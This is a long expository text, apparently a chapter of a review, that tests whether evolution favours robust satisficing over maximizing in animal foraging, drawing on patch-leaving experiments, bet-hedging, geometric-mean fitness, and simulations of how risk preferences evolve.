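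The argument doesn't hold for every kind of bad timing. Adler and Kotar (1999), in *Departure time versus departure rate*, studied the extreme case of an animal that leaves only when it gets lost. Their model came from watching *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode with 302 neurons, which left patches of bacteria in the laboratory when it wandered off and could not find its way back. Such a forager is equally likely to leave at any moment, however poor the patch has become, so natural selection can adjust only how often it gets lost.

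Suppose a patch yields food at a rate that declines exponentially, with depletion rate $\alpha$, and the journey to the next patch takes time $T$. A forager that stays for time $t$ then collects $(1-e^{-\alpha t})/\alpha$. If it gets lost at random after an average time $\bar t$, its expected meal is $\bar t/(1+\alpha\bar t)$, and its long-run intake is

$$R=\frac{\bar t/(1+\alpha\bar t)}{T+\bar t}.$$

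The wanderer's long-term rate of food intake is highest when its average stay is $\bar t=\sqrt{T/\alpha}$. Adler and Kotar found that the wanderer should stay longer on average than a forager that can choose when to leave only if $\alpha T$ exceeds about 3.2, which means that the journey takes longer than the animal would need to eat 96% of the food in a patch. If patches are closer together than that, the wanderer should leave sooner on average.

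For the bluegill sunfish that overstayed by up to 157%, Adler and Kotar estimated $\alpha T$ at about 0.1. At that value, the best wanderer would stay about 24% less time than the theorem predicts, so random leaving cannot explain why the fish overstayed. Adler and Kotar call these data an unsuitable test, because sunfish find prey one at a time and probably don't leave by getting lost. The calculation still shows that imprecision alone does not always produce overstaying.

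It also shows that averages can mislead, because when animals leave at random, a few very long stays raise the average. The median wanderer overstays only if $\alpha T$ exceeds about 22.5. Nonacs found that in most of his studies, stays were too long for some animals or trials and too short for others. Using medians might change how some of these studies are classified.

An animal may time its departure as well as its information allows and still misjudge the patch. The ideal learner modelled by Kilpatrick and colleagues stays too long in poor patches and leaves rich ones too soon. Its errors are largest when each patch holds only a few food items. When patches hold many items, the learner has enough evidence to recognise them, and it leaves when the marginal value theorem predicts.

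This pattern accounts for two of the three studies that fitted neither of Carmel and Ben-Haim's models. Mellgren's rats overused poor patches and underused good ones, and Ydenberg's great tits left rich patches too early and poor ones too late. Hubbard and Cook's parasitoid wasps also overused the less profitable patches, but did so less as they gained experience, as expected if they were learning.

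Learning does not explain why some animals overstayed in every patch. Hansen's pigeons stayed too long in all patches, especially the better ones, where a learner should have left early. The results from experiments with empty patches are also hard to reconcile with the theory. A bird can't know at once that a patch is empty, so even a rate-maximizer would search for a while. Kamil and Lima calculated how long it should search, and their jays, woodpeckers and starlings generally searched for longer.

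Roitberg modelled fruit flies that expected to find another tree either sooner (optimists) or later (pessimists) than they actually would. Both did nearly as well as the best strategy when their errors were small or moderate, but as the errors grew, the pessimists did worse than the optimists. Roitberg then found that optimistic flies were more common in nature. Because a fly that expects a long search has more reason to stay where it is, these results suggest that large errors can make overstaying more harmful than leaving early. Carmel and Ben-Haim's argument requires the opposite, that large errors make leaving early more harmful.

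### When food is plentiful or may run out

A forager might also overstay because it has little use for more food. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* models such an animal the way neuroscientists model decisions. An internal signal starts at zero when the forager enters a patch, rises steadily with time, and falls each time the animal finds food. The animal leaves when the signal reaches a set level. Without further changes to the model, the simulated animals usually stayed about as long as the theorem predicts, or slightly less, even when their signals were noisy.

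The model produces overstaying by adding a satisficing rule, under which extra food is worth less to an animal with a high average intake. If the value of extra food halves, the signal to leave rises half as fast and each find lowers it twice as much. The animal therefore leaves late when food is plentiful and nearly on time when it is scarce. This matches the results for the woodpeckers and the prefed jays, but not for the pigeons that overstayed more in poor habitats.

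The modellers added the rule to account for the overstaying that biologists had already observed, so its success in doing so is weak evidence for it. The relation between food supply and overstaying also depends on the mathematical form they chose for the declining value of food. Several versions of the decision signal lead to longer stays once the rule is in place, and the paper concludes that residence times alone would reveal little about which strategy an animal follows. The same difficulty affects Carmel and Ben-Haim's survey, which consists entirely of residence times.

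Hunger can also delay departure when the animal might not find another patch. The marginal value theorem assumes it always will. In *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints*, Guo and Hermundstad (2026) instead model a forager that has found one patch and doesn't know whether there are others nearby. It explores only as far as it can go and still get back before it starves.

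Suppose the known patch yields 1 unit of energy a minute and travelling uses 1 unit a minute. To search an area ten minutes away, the forager needs 20 units for the round trip, so it must feed for 20 minutes first. If the patch yields only half a unit a minute, it must feed for 40 minutes. The forager therefore has to stay longer in a poorer patch, even though a poorer patch is a reason to leave earlier under the marginal value theorem.

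This is close in spirit to robust satisficing, since the forager guards against the worst case, in which there is no other food. It resembles the bird that collects enough food for its needs and the journey before it moves. But Guo and Hermundstad's forager uses probabilities. It has a belief about how densely patches are scattered, and it plans the trips that maximize its expected energy within the limit set by its reserves.

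The model does not directly explain the survey results, because its known patch never runs down. Guo and Hermundstad expect that depletion would make other patches more attractive but also slow the forager's saving for the trip. The net effect would depend on how fast the food runs out. The prefed jays are also evidence against this explanation, because a bird that has already eaten should be ready to leave sooner, and the jays stayed longer.

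### Overstaying and slow decisions in people

People overstay too, even in experiments where they cannot starve. Harhen and Bornstein (2023), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, propose that this comes from uncertainty about the environment. The forager in their model learns what kinds of patches exist as it forages, and the less certain it is, the less weight it gives to rewards far in the future. This favors staying, because the rewards of another patch come only after a journey. In their patch-leaving task, people's overstaying changed with the richness and variability of the environment in ways that fit the model.

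The human results count against the 2005 model more than the animal results do. In on-screen foraging tasks, travel between patches is simply a wait, which takes time but almost no energy. If travel takes only time, a robust satisficer with equal fractional errors leaves exactly when a maximizer does. The model attributes overstaying to the energy used in travel, so it can't explain why people overstay in these tasks. But people and pigeons may overstay for different reasons.

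Psychologists have tested info-gap predictions directly in one other kind of decision. In *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks*, Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010) looked at experiments in which people identified a noisy stimulus as one of two possibilities over many trials. Someone who answers quickly gets through more trials but makes more mistakes. If people maximize their rate of reward, a standard model of such decisions predicts a single curve relating error rate to decision time, with no free parameters.

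Only about 30% of the participants came close to this curve. The others generally took too long over their decisions, much as foragers stay too long in patches. Zacksenhouse and colleagues asked whether these people might be guarding against uncertainty, either as maximin choosers, who allow for an error of fixed size, or as robust satisficers, who aim to reach a fixed reward.

When the uncertainty was about the time between a response and the next stimulus, the maximin curves matched the slower participants well, and better than the robust-satisficing curves. When it was about how clear the stimulus was, neither set of curves fitted the data adequately. This is some evidence that people give up reward for security, but the results support a fixed allowance for error over a fixed requirement. However, the task had no equivalent of a survival threshold, and a defender of robust satisficing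 in foraging could say that a fixed requirement makes most sense when missing it is fatal.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the animal's need, the energy it uses in travelling and the reliability of the food separately. Caraco and colleagues raised juncos' needs by lowering the temperature, without changing their food. To vary the energy used in travelling, an experimenter could make some birds fly up to the next patch and others wait the same length of time for it to open. To vary reliability, the other patches could yield either the same amount each time or varying amounts with the same average.

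The table gives the predictions of each theory, compared with the theorem's departure time.

| Explanation | Animal has eaten beforehand | Travel takes time but no energy | Other patches become less reliable, with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal value theorem | No change | No overstaying | No change |
| Robust satisficing | Stays longer | No overstaying | Stays longer, if it allows for more error there |
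| Predators and energy reserves | Usually stays longer | Overstaying persists | No clear prediction |
| Leaving at random | No change | Depends on depletion and travel time | No change |
| Learning about patch quality | No change | Overstaying persists in poor patches | Larger errors, if patches are harder to tell apart |
| Extra food worth less to a well-fed animal | Stays longer | Overstaying persists | No clear prediction |
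| Saving energy for the way back | Leaves sooner | No need to save | Stays longer, if patches seem scarcer |

Feeding an animal beforehand does not distinguish robust satisficing from the theories about reserves and well-fed animals, but eliminating the energy it uses to travel does. Of these theories, only Carmel and Ben-Haim's model predicts that the animal, hungry or well-fed, would then behave exactly like a maximizer. The saving forager's delay in leaving would also disappear, but earlier feeding has the opposite effect on that delay.

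If the experimenter also measures the bird's need, the model predicts how far a patch's yield should fall before the bird leaves. Suppose other patches yield 1.5 units a minute and the bird has 100 minutes left. The table gives the patch's predicted yield when the bird leaves, as a percentage of the yield elsewhere.

| Energy used on the journey | Robust satisficer that needs 10 units | Robust satisficer that needs 90 units | Maximizer |
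|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 50% | 90% | 93% |
| 2 units | 83% | 98% | 99% |

The effect of need on departure time should therefore depend on how demanding the travel is. Lowering the need from 90 units to 10 should delay departure greatly when travel is demanding and much less when it is easy. None of the rival theories predicts these particular numbers, and an experimenter who had measured both the need and the demands of travel would have no parameter left to adjust afterwards.

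The tests of reliability should also control for experience. A bird that has visited the variable patches hundreds of times may know their odds, and a threshold-seeker that knew them would also be wary of an unreliable patch when its need was low. Experimenters should therefore test some birds soon after they arrive and others after long training, with the same average yields. If overstaying is robust satisficing in response to unknown error, the newcomers should overstay most. If the trained birds overstay just as much, they are either avoiding a risk they understand or following a fixed rule.

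## What natural selection rewards besides survival

Robust satisficers might not spread even if experiments showed that animals choose by robustness and that robust choices keep more of them alive. Selection favours the types that leave the most descendants, and an animal that survives without breeding leaves none. The argument's fourth premise, that selection favours what survives, omits reproduction.

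Suppose an animal breeds once, at the end of winter, and then dies. A careful type feeds in safe places with enough food, so 95% survive the winter, and each survivor leaves one offspring, counting only young that live until the next winter begins. A greedy type feeds in richer but more dangerous places. Only 80% survive, but the extra food lets each survivor leave 1.5 offspring on average. For every animal that enters the winter, the careful type leaves 0.95 offspring and the greedy type leaves 1.2. If each type starts with 1,000 animals, after ten winters there are about 600 careful ones and 6,200 greedy ones. The careful type would leave more offspring only if greedy survivors averaged fewer than about 1.19 each.

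### How much surplus food is worth

Whether the greedy type wins therefore depends on how well animals can turn extra food into young. Field data on this are scarce. *Influence of Foraging Effort and Diet on Maternal Energy Stores*, a study of gray seals, notes that feeding, diet and breeding success are hard to record in the same free-ranging animals. *Reproductive success is energetically linked to foraging efficiency in Antarctic fur seals* reports greater breeding success among mothers that foraged more efficiently. These mothers gained energy faster but did not use less of it.

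Extra food can also improve the quality of offspring without increasing their number. In *Experimentally manipulated food availability affects offspring quality but not quantity*, researchers made some zebra finches work harder for the same diet. These birds reared as many chicks as finches that had easier access to food, but their chicks grew less, and a chick's chance of surviving from day 15 to day 31 depended on its growth.

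The value of a surplus also depends on when the animal finds it. Income breeders feed their young on what they find during the breeding season. Capital breeders rely on energy stored earlier, so they can turn an autumn surplus into young in spring. A small songbird in midwinter can do neither, because it can't store much fat and won't breed for months. Surplus food is worth little to an animal whose reserves are full, or to one that must feed near predators to get it. In Nonacs's simulations with hidden predators, maximizing intake did far less harm to parents feeding young than to animals that only had to survive. The fourth premise therefore fits the songbird much better than it fits a seal with a pup.

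When opportunities are rare, selection can also favour a secure payoff over a higher average one. In *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism*, Evans (2018) proves that when payoffs are very rare compared with deaths, evolution selects for the lowest risk of getting nothing rather than the highest average income. His examples are rare, life-changing events such as disasters and gluts. An animal that will probably see one glut in its life gains more from a sure share of it than from a small chance of a huge share. This resembles satisficing, but few foragers eat rarely enough for the result to apply to their ordinary feeding.

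### Shared and independent risk

The comparison between the careful and greedy types depends on the greedy type losing a fifth of its members every winter. If it instead lost all of its members in one winter out of five, each animal's chance of surviving a winter would still be 80%, but the whole type would probably be gone within a few years. Risk is called independent when it strikes each member of a type separately, as when a hawk takes one bird in twenty, and shared when it strikes all members at once, as when a seed crop fails.

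Suppose each member of a steady type always leaves 2 offspring, and each member of a variable type leaves either 0.5 (one for every two parents) or 4, with equal chance. If members' outcomes are independent, half of the variable type do badly and half do well in every generation, so the type averages 2.25 offspring and outgrows the steady type. If all members have the same outcome, the variable type halves in a bad generation and quadruples in a good one. After one of each, it has only doubled, while the steady type has quadrupled.

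The relevant average for shared risk is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers. For the variable type it is $\sqrt{0.5\times 4}$, or about 1.41 offspring a generation, compared with 2 for the steady type.

| After ten generations, from one founder | Steady type | Variable type |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk | 1,024 | 3,325 |
| Shared risk, five good and five bad generations | 1,024 | 32 |

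The expected size of the variable type is 3,325 under shared risk too. A few very lucky histories produce that high average, but the type falls behind in most. It leads after ten generations only if at least seven were good, which has a probability of about 17%. After a hundred generations, its probability of leading is less than one in 2,000. Sadowski and Sarver (2024), in *Adaptive Preferences*, prove more generally that the type with the higher long-run growth rate almost surely eventually outnumbers its rival by any factor, even if the rival's expected population is larger at every date.

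The formula for that growth rate comes from an economist, Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*. Suppose that conditions $\omega$ occur in a share $p_\omega$ of generations, and that members of a type then leave $m_\omega$ offspring on average. The long-run growth rate, in logarithms, is

$$\Lambda=\sum_\omega p_\omega \ln m_\omega.$$

Independent risk affects only the averages $m_\omega$, where individuals' good and bad luck cancel out. Shared risk makes $m_\omega$ differ from one generation to the next. For a given mean, this variation lowers the average logarithm of $m_\omega$, because a type that halves must then double to recover. When conditions never change, there is only one $m$, and the type with the highest expected number of offspring wins.

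Robson concluded from this that a type can grow faster when its members take a gamble that is worse for each of them. Suppose members of one type all leave 0.5 offspring or all leave 4, depending on a risk they share. Members of another type leave 0.5 or 3, each facing a separate risk. If both outcomes are equally likely in each case, any individual would have better prospects in the first type. But in the long run the first type grows by a factor of 1.41 a generation and the second by 1.75.

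Most risks in nature are partly shared. Suppose that in good years most of the variable type leave 4 offspring and the rest leave 0.5, and that the proportions are reversed in bad years. If 75% of members do well in good years and 25% in bad ones, the type grows by a factor of about 2.07, which is still faster than the steady type. At 80% and 20%, it grows by a factor of about 1.99, which is slower. The variable type therefore grows faster unless at least nearly four-fifths of its members do well in good years and the same share do badly in bad years.

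Even independent risk lowers a type's effective fitness somewhat in a small population. John Gillespie showed in 1974 that, when population size is roughly constant, the reduction is about the variance in offspring number divided by the population size. In a population of a thousand, a variance of 3 would lower fitness by only 0.003 offspring.

Robust satisficers, which can tolerate large errors, gain most when all members of their type make the same mistake. If all the birds in a type inherit the same wrong estimate of how rich the habitat is, they fail together. If each bird instead misjudges its own patch, some guess too high and others too low, and the type's losses are spread over every generation.

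### Bet-hedging

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it reduces the variance of fitness but also lowers its arithmetic mean. The usual example is a desert plant that lives for one season. If all its seeds germinate after the first rain, a drought can kill them all. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), Dan Cohen worked out what share of the seeds should germinate each year.

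Suppose that half of all years are good. A seed that germinates produces 10 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 80% of the seeds that stay in the soil survive to the next year.

| Share of seeds that germinate | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
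| 50% | 5.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 9.08 | 0.08 | 4.58 | 0.85 |
| All | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The plant with the highest expected number of seeds germinates everything and dies out in the first bad year. The best share is about 46%. If $p$ is the chance of a good year, $Y$ the yield of a germinated seed in such a year and $s$ the survival of a dormant one, the best share is

$$g^*=\frac{pY-s}{Y-s}.$$

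When the yield is large, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is close to $p$, the probability of a good year. If good years come 80% of the time, the plant should germinate about 78% of its seeds. Bet-hedging protects the plant against bad years, but the right amount depends on how often they come, which the robust satisficer ignores.

Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert behave roughly as the model predicts. Gremer and Venable fitted field records of several species to a similar model and found that those whose success after germination varied most from year to year kept the largest share of their seeds in the soil. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* reports this result but suggests that the seed bank could have caused the variation. A large seed bank protects a species from its worst years, so mutations that make its success more variable can spread. Comparing species can't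 show which came first, but in both explanations the seed bank reduces the effect of bad years.

Evidence for other plants is often weaker. *The Bet-Hedging Strategies for Seedling Emergence of Calligonum mongolicum* describes a desert shrub in northwestern China. About 40% of its seedlings emerged in spring and another 7% in late summer or early autumn. The researchers call this bet-hedging, but to confirm it they would have to show that late emergence leaves the plant with fewer seedlings on average and saves its line in years when the spring seedlings die.

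Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann's 1987 review *What is bet-hedging?* distinguished two forms of bet-hedging. Every member of a type can play safe, or members can behave differently so that some succeed whatever happens. The second form can do better. If one in six members of the steady type takes the shared gamble, which yields 4 offspring in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, and the rest take the certain 2, the type averages about 2.33 in good years and 1.75 in bad ones. Its geometric mean is about 2.02, slightly above the 2 it would have if every member played safe.

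Heller and Nehama, in *Evolutionary foundation for heterogeneity in risk aversion*, show that populations with mixed degrees of risk aversion grow fastest when they face shared risk. The least risk-averse member is indifferent between a gamble and a safe option equal to its arithmetic mean, and the most risk-averse is indifferent between the gamble and a safe option equal to its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). For the gamble between 0.5 and 4, these means are 2.25 and about 0.89. Everyone should take a safe option that gives more than 2.25 offspring, no one should take one that gives less than 0.89, and between these values some should gamble and others should not. So under shared risk, selection may favour a mixture of cautious and bold animals rather than a population of robust satisficers.

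All these growth rates assume large populations. A small one may die out before its long-run rate matters. Suppose one type grows by 5% every year, and another either doubles or shrinks to 60%, with equal probability. The second has the higher geometric mean growth, about 1.10 against 1.05. But five bad years in a row would reduce ten of its members to fewer than one, while ten members of the first type would never be in danger. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* finds that the variance of growth matters separately, and cites earlier work in which the expected winner changed at population sizes of around a hundred. This is the best argument for caution in the evolutionary literature, because a small group has its own survival threshold.

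### Exceptions to the dislike of shared risk

Robson's model implies that evolved animals should dislike shared risk more than independent risk. Later economists found that this depends on how a species breeds. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) models births and deaths as continuous and separates environmental variations, which change birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which suddenly reduce the population. A population that grows by 1% a day in half of all weeks and by 3% in the others ends up almost exactly as large as one that grows by a steady 2%. The shared variation therefore has almost no effect on its size, but a disaster that kills half the population sets its growth back by one doubling.

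The effect of shared risk can also depend on age. In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) find that independent risk still affects the growth rate only through the mean outcome. But under certain conditions, shared risk in fertility raises the growth rate when it affects young animals and lowers it when it affects old ones. A general preference for steady results would therefore not suit every species or every stage of life.

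### Contests for few breeding places

In some species most males never breed. Dekel and Scotchmer cite a study of elephant seals in which only about 9% of the males bred during their lives. In such a species, a male that reliably reaches average condition is likely to leave no offspring.

Suppose that males vary in strength around an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the strongest 9% breed. A male then needs a strength of about 12.7. If a few males follow a riskier way of growing up that has the same average but a standard deviation of 3, about 19% of them reach that level, so the risk roughly doubles their chance of breeding. As in the energy budget rule, the riskier option is better because the average male falls short of the requirement. For the same reason, robustness can't help a male choose between the two options.

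Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, tested the common belief that such contests always favour risk-takers. In their main model, a large population divides at random into groups, and the member of each group with the highest result produces all of that group's offspring, who inherit its way of choosing. Their examples include these three options, each with an average result of 1:

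| Option | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Steady | Always 1 |
| Usually good | 1.5 two-thirds of the time, otherwise 0 |
| Rarely great | 2.5 one-third of the time, otherwise 0.25 |

In groups of two, the usually good option beats the steady one two-thirds of the time, and the steady option beats the rarely great one just as often. But the rarely great option beats the usually good one five times in nine, so no option beats both of the others, and risk is neither good nor bad in itself. In larger groups, a result of 1 seldom wins. By our calculation, the rarely great type gains on the steady type in groups of five or more, however many of each are in the group.

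Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in sufficiently large groups, selection favours the option most likely to produce the very highest results, however it performs otherwise. They call this property tail dominance. If two options have the same average, the one with more spread-out results is tail dominant.

The outcome changes again if a single contest covers the whole population. Suppose one type gets 1 or 2 with equal chance, and another gets 0 or 2. In small, separate groups the first type slowly takes over, because it wins when nobody gets a 2. In a very large contest somebody always gets a 2, so a result of 1 is worth no more than 0, and chance decides which type wins. A type is sure to dominate such a contest only if it can get results its rivals can't.

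Dekel and Scotchmer asked whether such contests explain why men take more risks than women. They call their evidence "at best indirect", since it depends on risk-taking being heritable and on human ancestors having competed in this way. Their model still shows that a single species may need more than one way of foraging. A male may do best to take risks with his food when building up for a contest, and to play safe when he only has to live until the next one.

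### Errors of unknown size

Steady results differ from robustness to unknown error. Bet-hedging and aversion to shared risk arise in models where the odds are fixed and selection has had time to favour types suited to them. The claim that robust satisficers outlast maximizers depends on selection favouring animals that guard against errors with unknown odds.

The closest result in the evolutionary literature concerns Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment. An urn holds one black ball and two others, each of which may be red or yellow. People usually prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, because the second choice only adds yellow as a winning color to both bets in the first. In both cases, people choose the bet whose odds they know.

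Sadowski and Sarver use Robson's formula to explain how selection could produce this. Each member of a type draws its own ball from an urn, and all the urns have the same contents. They are equally likely to hold zero, one or two red balls. A win brings one offspring and a loss brings none.

| Bet | Share who win if there are 2, 1 or 0 red balls | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 |
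| Red | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.61 |

A type that bets on red dies out the first time there are no red balls, so selection favours the bets with known odds, as in the experiment. The animals are avoiding a shared risk, and evolution has weighted the three possible urns correctly, so they are not guarding against unknown error. Sadowski and Sarver point out that this mechanism would produce no aversion to unknown odds if every animal drew from its own separately filled urn. They don't claim to explain the aversion in such cases, but suggest that animals might carry over a habit that evolved under shared risk.

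A type can also avoid the danger even if none of its members is cautious. Neither red nor yellow is a safe bet on its own, but if half of the members bet on each, a third of them win whatever the urn holds, just as if all had bet on black. Under robust satisficing, each animal chooses a safe option, which may leave the type worse off than spreading its bets would.

In *Ambiguity aversion in rhesus macaques (2010)*, researchers trained four monkeys to choose between options with visible chances of a large or small drink of juice, then hid the chances for one option on some trials. Like people, the monkeys preferred the option whose odds they could see. This makes it more plausible that an aversion to unknown odds evolved, but it doesn't show whether shared risk, unknown error or something else produced it.

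In Sadowski and Sarver's model, an animal that knows the odds can also look as if it prepares for the worst. Suppose an animal has to set its body up for a certain intake before it knows what it will find. It loses 1.5 units of value for every unit below that target and gains only 0.5 for every unit above. A source that yields 10 or 30 units with equal chance is then worth 15 to the animal, whichever target it sets between those amounts, while a certain 20 is worth 20. An observer who did not see the preparation would conclude that the animal gives too much weight to bad outcomes. Under some kinds of preparation, the animal's choices exactly match those of one that assumes the worst distribution within a set distance of the true one. This is much like an info-gap model with a fixed size of error, except that the set of distributions is centred on the true odds rather than a doubtful estimate,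 and its size depends on the value lost in preparing.

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, Sadowski and Sarver (2026) conclude that evolved animals should respond to news by keeping to the plan that was best beforehand. In the urn example, suppose an animal learns that its ball is not yellow and may now bet on black or red. If yellow would have paid, the best plan was "red or yellow", so it should choose red. If yellow would have paid nothing, it should choose black. The right choice depends on a prize the animal can no longer win, but a robust satisficer that considered only what could still happen would choose the same way in both cases.

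Selection can reward robustness even if no animal knows the odds of error, as long as errors are common enough. Suppose robust satisficers give up food that would have let them raise 10% more young in an ordinary year, but leave ten times as many young as maximizers in a famine year. If each famine strikes the whole population, the robust type wins only if famines come more often than about once in 25 years. If famines strike individuals independently, the robust type wins only if each animal faces one more often than about once in ten years.

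The famines also have to be of the right severity, and that range was very narrow for the bird deciding whether to leave its patch. Robustness to errors that never occur only lowers fitness, so selection works against it.

Sadowski and Sarver find that even when conditions are redrawn from time to time, the winning type maximizes its growth rate, using its best guess of the odds from all the information so far. This addresses a defender's possible objection that environments change, so the past is a poor guide to the odds of error. In Galeazzi and Rich's simulations, animals act on sets of possible probabilities, and those that choose by the worst case do poorly when they face nature alone (see the next section).

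Robson's model and those that build on it show selection for low variance when risk is shared, and for choices that fit the odds the type has faced. They don't show selection for robustness to unknown error as such, and selection can't favour a trait in advance for a danger that no ancestor faced. If an entirely new kind of famine came, robust satisficers might happen to survive it when others did not, but the survivor might instead be a maximizing type that had spread its members over many places.

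### Which style each set of conditions favours

| Value of surplus food | Kind of risk | Threshold or contest | Style that selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: reserves full, breeding far off or predators near | Independent | Survival threshold below the expected intake | Threshold-seeker, or a robust satisficer whose error sizes fit the real odds |
| Low | Independent | Survival threshold above the expected intake | Threshold-seeker that gambles |
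| High: food becomes young | Independent | None | Maximizer of expected offspring |
| High | Shared, in a large population | None | Type with the highest geometric mean, often a mixture of cautious and bold members |
| High or low | Shared, in a small population | The group itself can die out | Steadier type than the geometric mean alone suggests |
| High | Independent | Contests in small groups | No general winner |
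| High | Independent | Contests in large groups | Risk-taker with the best chance of the highest results |
| High or low | Errors of unknown size, with stable odds over many generations | Any | Type whose choices fit those odds, whether or not it is robust |

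## Decision rules in simulated evolution and among firms

Nobody measured the needs of the animals in Carmel and Ben-Haim's survey, and biologists can only infer which rules animals follow and what selection has favored. In a computer simulation, the programmer sets the decision rules, the threshold for failure and the conditions for reproduction, so if a cautious type spreads, anyone can trace why. Economists have built similar models in which firms fail when they run out of cash.

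### Rare gambles in small populations

Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated agents that each gamble once in their lives. An agent inherits a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1. It wins $1/\chi$ with probability $\chi$, and otherwise gets nothing. An agent with $\chi=1$ always gets 1, while one with $\chi=0.1$ gets 10 about one time in ten. The average payoff is 1 for every value of $\chi$, so a maximizer would have no reason to prefer one value over another.

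In each generation, the program fills a population of fixed size by drawing parents at random in proportion to their payoffs. Offspring inherit their parent's $\chi$, except for 1% that receive a new random value. Hintze and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times for 1,000 generations each. If caution made no difference, the average $\chi$ would stay near 0.5. In populations of 100 it rose to about 0.69, while in populations of 5,000 or 10,000 the agents showed little or no preference.

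The fixed population size explains the difference. Suppose one agent with $\chi=0.1$ lives among 99 agents that always get 1. When it wins, it holds 10 of a total payoff of 109, so it can expect about 9.2 of the next generation's 100 places instead of 10. Because it wins only one time in ten, it leaves 0.92 offspring on average. In a population of 10,000, its win would barely change the total, and it would leave 0.999. Gillespie described this loss of fitness from variance, although the simulated agents lost only about half of what his formula predicts.

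Hintze and colleagues then lowered the stakes by giving every agent a fixed payoff on top of the gamble. Larger fixed payoffs weakened the preference for caution. If every agent in the example received an extra 9 units, the bold agent would leave about 0.999 offspring even in a population of 100. Repeating the gamble also weakened the preference, because good and bad luck average out over a lifetime, but small populations still evolved some caution with ten gambles in a lifetime.

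Large populations can evolve caution if their members compete in small groups. Hintze and colleagues divided about 16,000 agents into 128 groups of 128. The agents became cautious even when half of each group moved to other groups each generation, because each agent still competed for places only with its current group.

These results apply to a few momentous choices, such as mating, which Hintze and colleagues suggest as an example, whereas a small bird chooses where to feed many times a day. The simulated agents also know the odds and have no survival threshold to reach, so the simulations show selection for low variance but not for robust satisficing. Even in the small populations, many runs ended with a bold type in the majority.

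Cautious agents have a smaller advantage in a direct contest between two types than the average of 0.69 might suggest. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, simulated a cautious type that always gets 10 and a bold type that gets 5 or 15 with equal chance. Each run began with equal numbers of both and usually continued until one had taken over. When agents had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the cautious type won 53% to 56% of runs at every population size tested, from 10 to 1,000.

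Gillespie's rule can explain this constant figure. In a population ten times as large, the cautious type's advantage is a tenth as big, but the contest lasts about ten times as long. In Hintze and colleagues' simulations, the contest in large populations probably had too little time to finish, since the runs stopped after 1,000 generations and mutation kept adding new types.

The cautious type had no measurable advantage when individuals made ten choices in a lifetime. Kolodny and Stern conclude that selection for long-term breeding success is unlikely to make animals cautious about everyday foraging, although selection for short-term survival might.

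### When only the best-fed animals breed

Kolodny and Stern also simulated populations in which only a certain share of agents, those with the highest payoffs, could breed. All the breeders had the same expected number of offspring, however far above the cut-off they were. Kolodny and Stern point out that female vipers and albatrosses breed only if they are in good enough condition, and that in red deer a few males father most of the young.

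| Bold type's possible payoffs | Its chance of beating the cautious type's 10 | Share of population that breeds | Type that usually takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 15 | 50% | Best 75% | Cautious |
| 5 or 15 | 50% | Best 10% | Bold |
| 8.3 or 25 | 10% | Best 20% | Cautious |

The results for gambles with two outcomes fit the rule that the bold type spreads if its chance of beating the safe payoff is larger than the share of the population that breeds. In the last row, the bold type wins a very large payoff one time in ten, but a fifth of the population breeds. If the population starts with equal numbers of each type, lucky bold agents take a quarter of the breeding places and cautious agents take the rest. The bold type's share then halves in every generation. Its average payoff and variance are the same as in the first two rows, so neither is enough to predict which type wins.

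A breeding cut-off, like the contests between elephant seals, often sets a higher threshold than survival does. In these simulations, the threshold also rises when rivals do better, so an agent cannot treat it as a fixed need.

### Contests between many decision rules

Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, have a larger number of rules compete. Their agents choose between pairs of gambles with rewards of 10 to 100 points and winning chances of 5% to 95%. Each rule combines an attitude to risk, a way of misjudging probabilities, and some randomness that makes agents sometimes pick the option they value less. A rule's share of the population grows or shrinks over 100 generations according to the value of the options it chooses.

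Wu and Pulcu first had 15 rules compete. Agents that weighed rewards and probabilities accurately, and so tried to maximize expected reward, dominated when choices were only slightly random. When choices were highly random, a risk-seeking rule did better. Wu and Pulcu then had 1,000 random rules compete in each of 10,000 simulated environments, and the winners were mostly risk-seeking.

The risk-seeking rules won because agents using them chose the better option more often. In this model, a risk-seeking agent raises each reward to a power greater than 1, which stretches the differences between rewards. If two options each pay out half the time, one paying 20 points and the other 30, an accurate agent values them at 10 and 15. An agent that judges the probabilities correctly but uses the best rule's power of about 1.88 values them at about 140 and 299. The same amount of randomness is then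 much less likely to make it choose the wrong one. When Wu and Pulcu made the accurate agents less random, those agents' disadvantage shrank.

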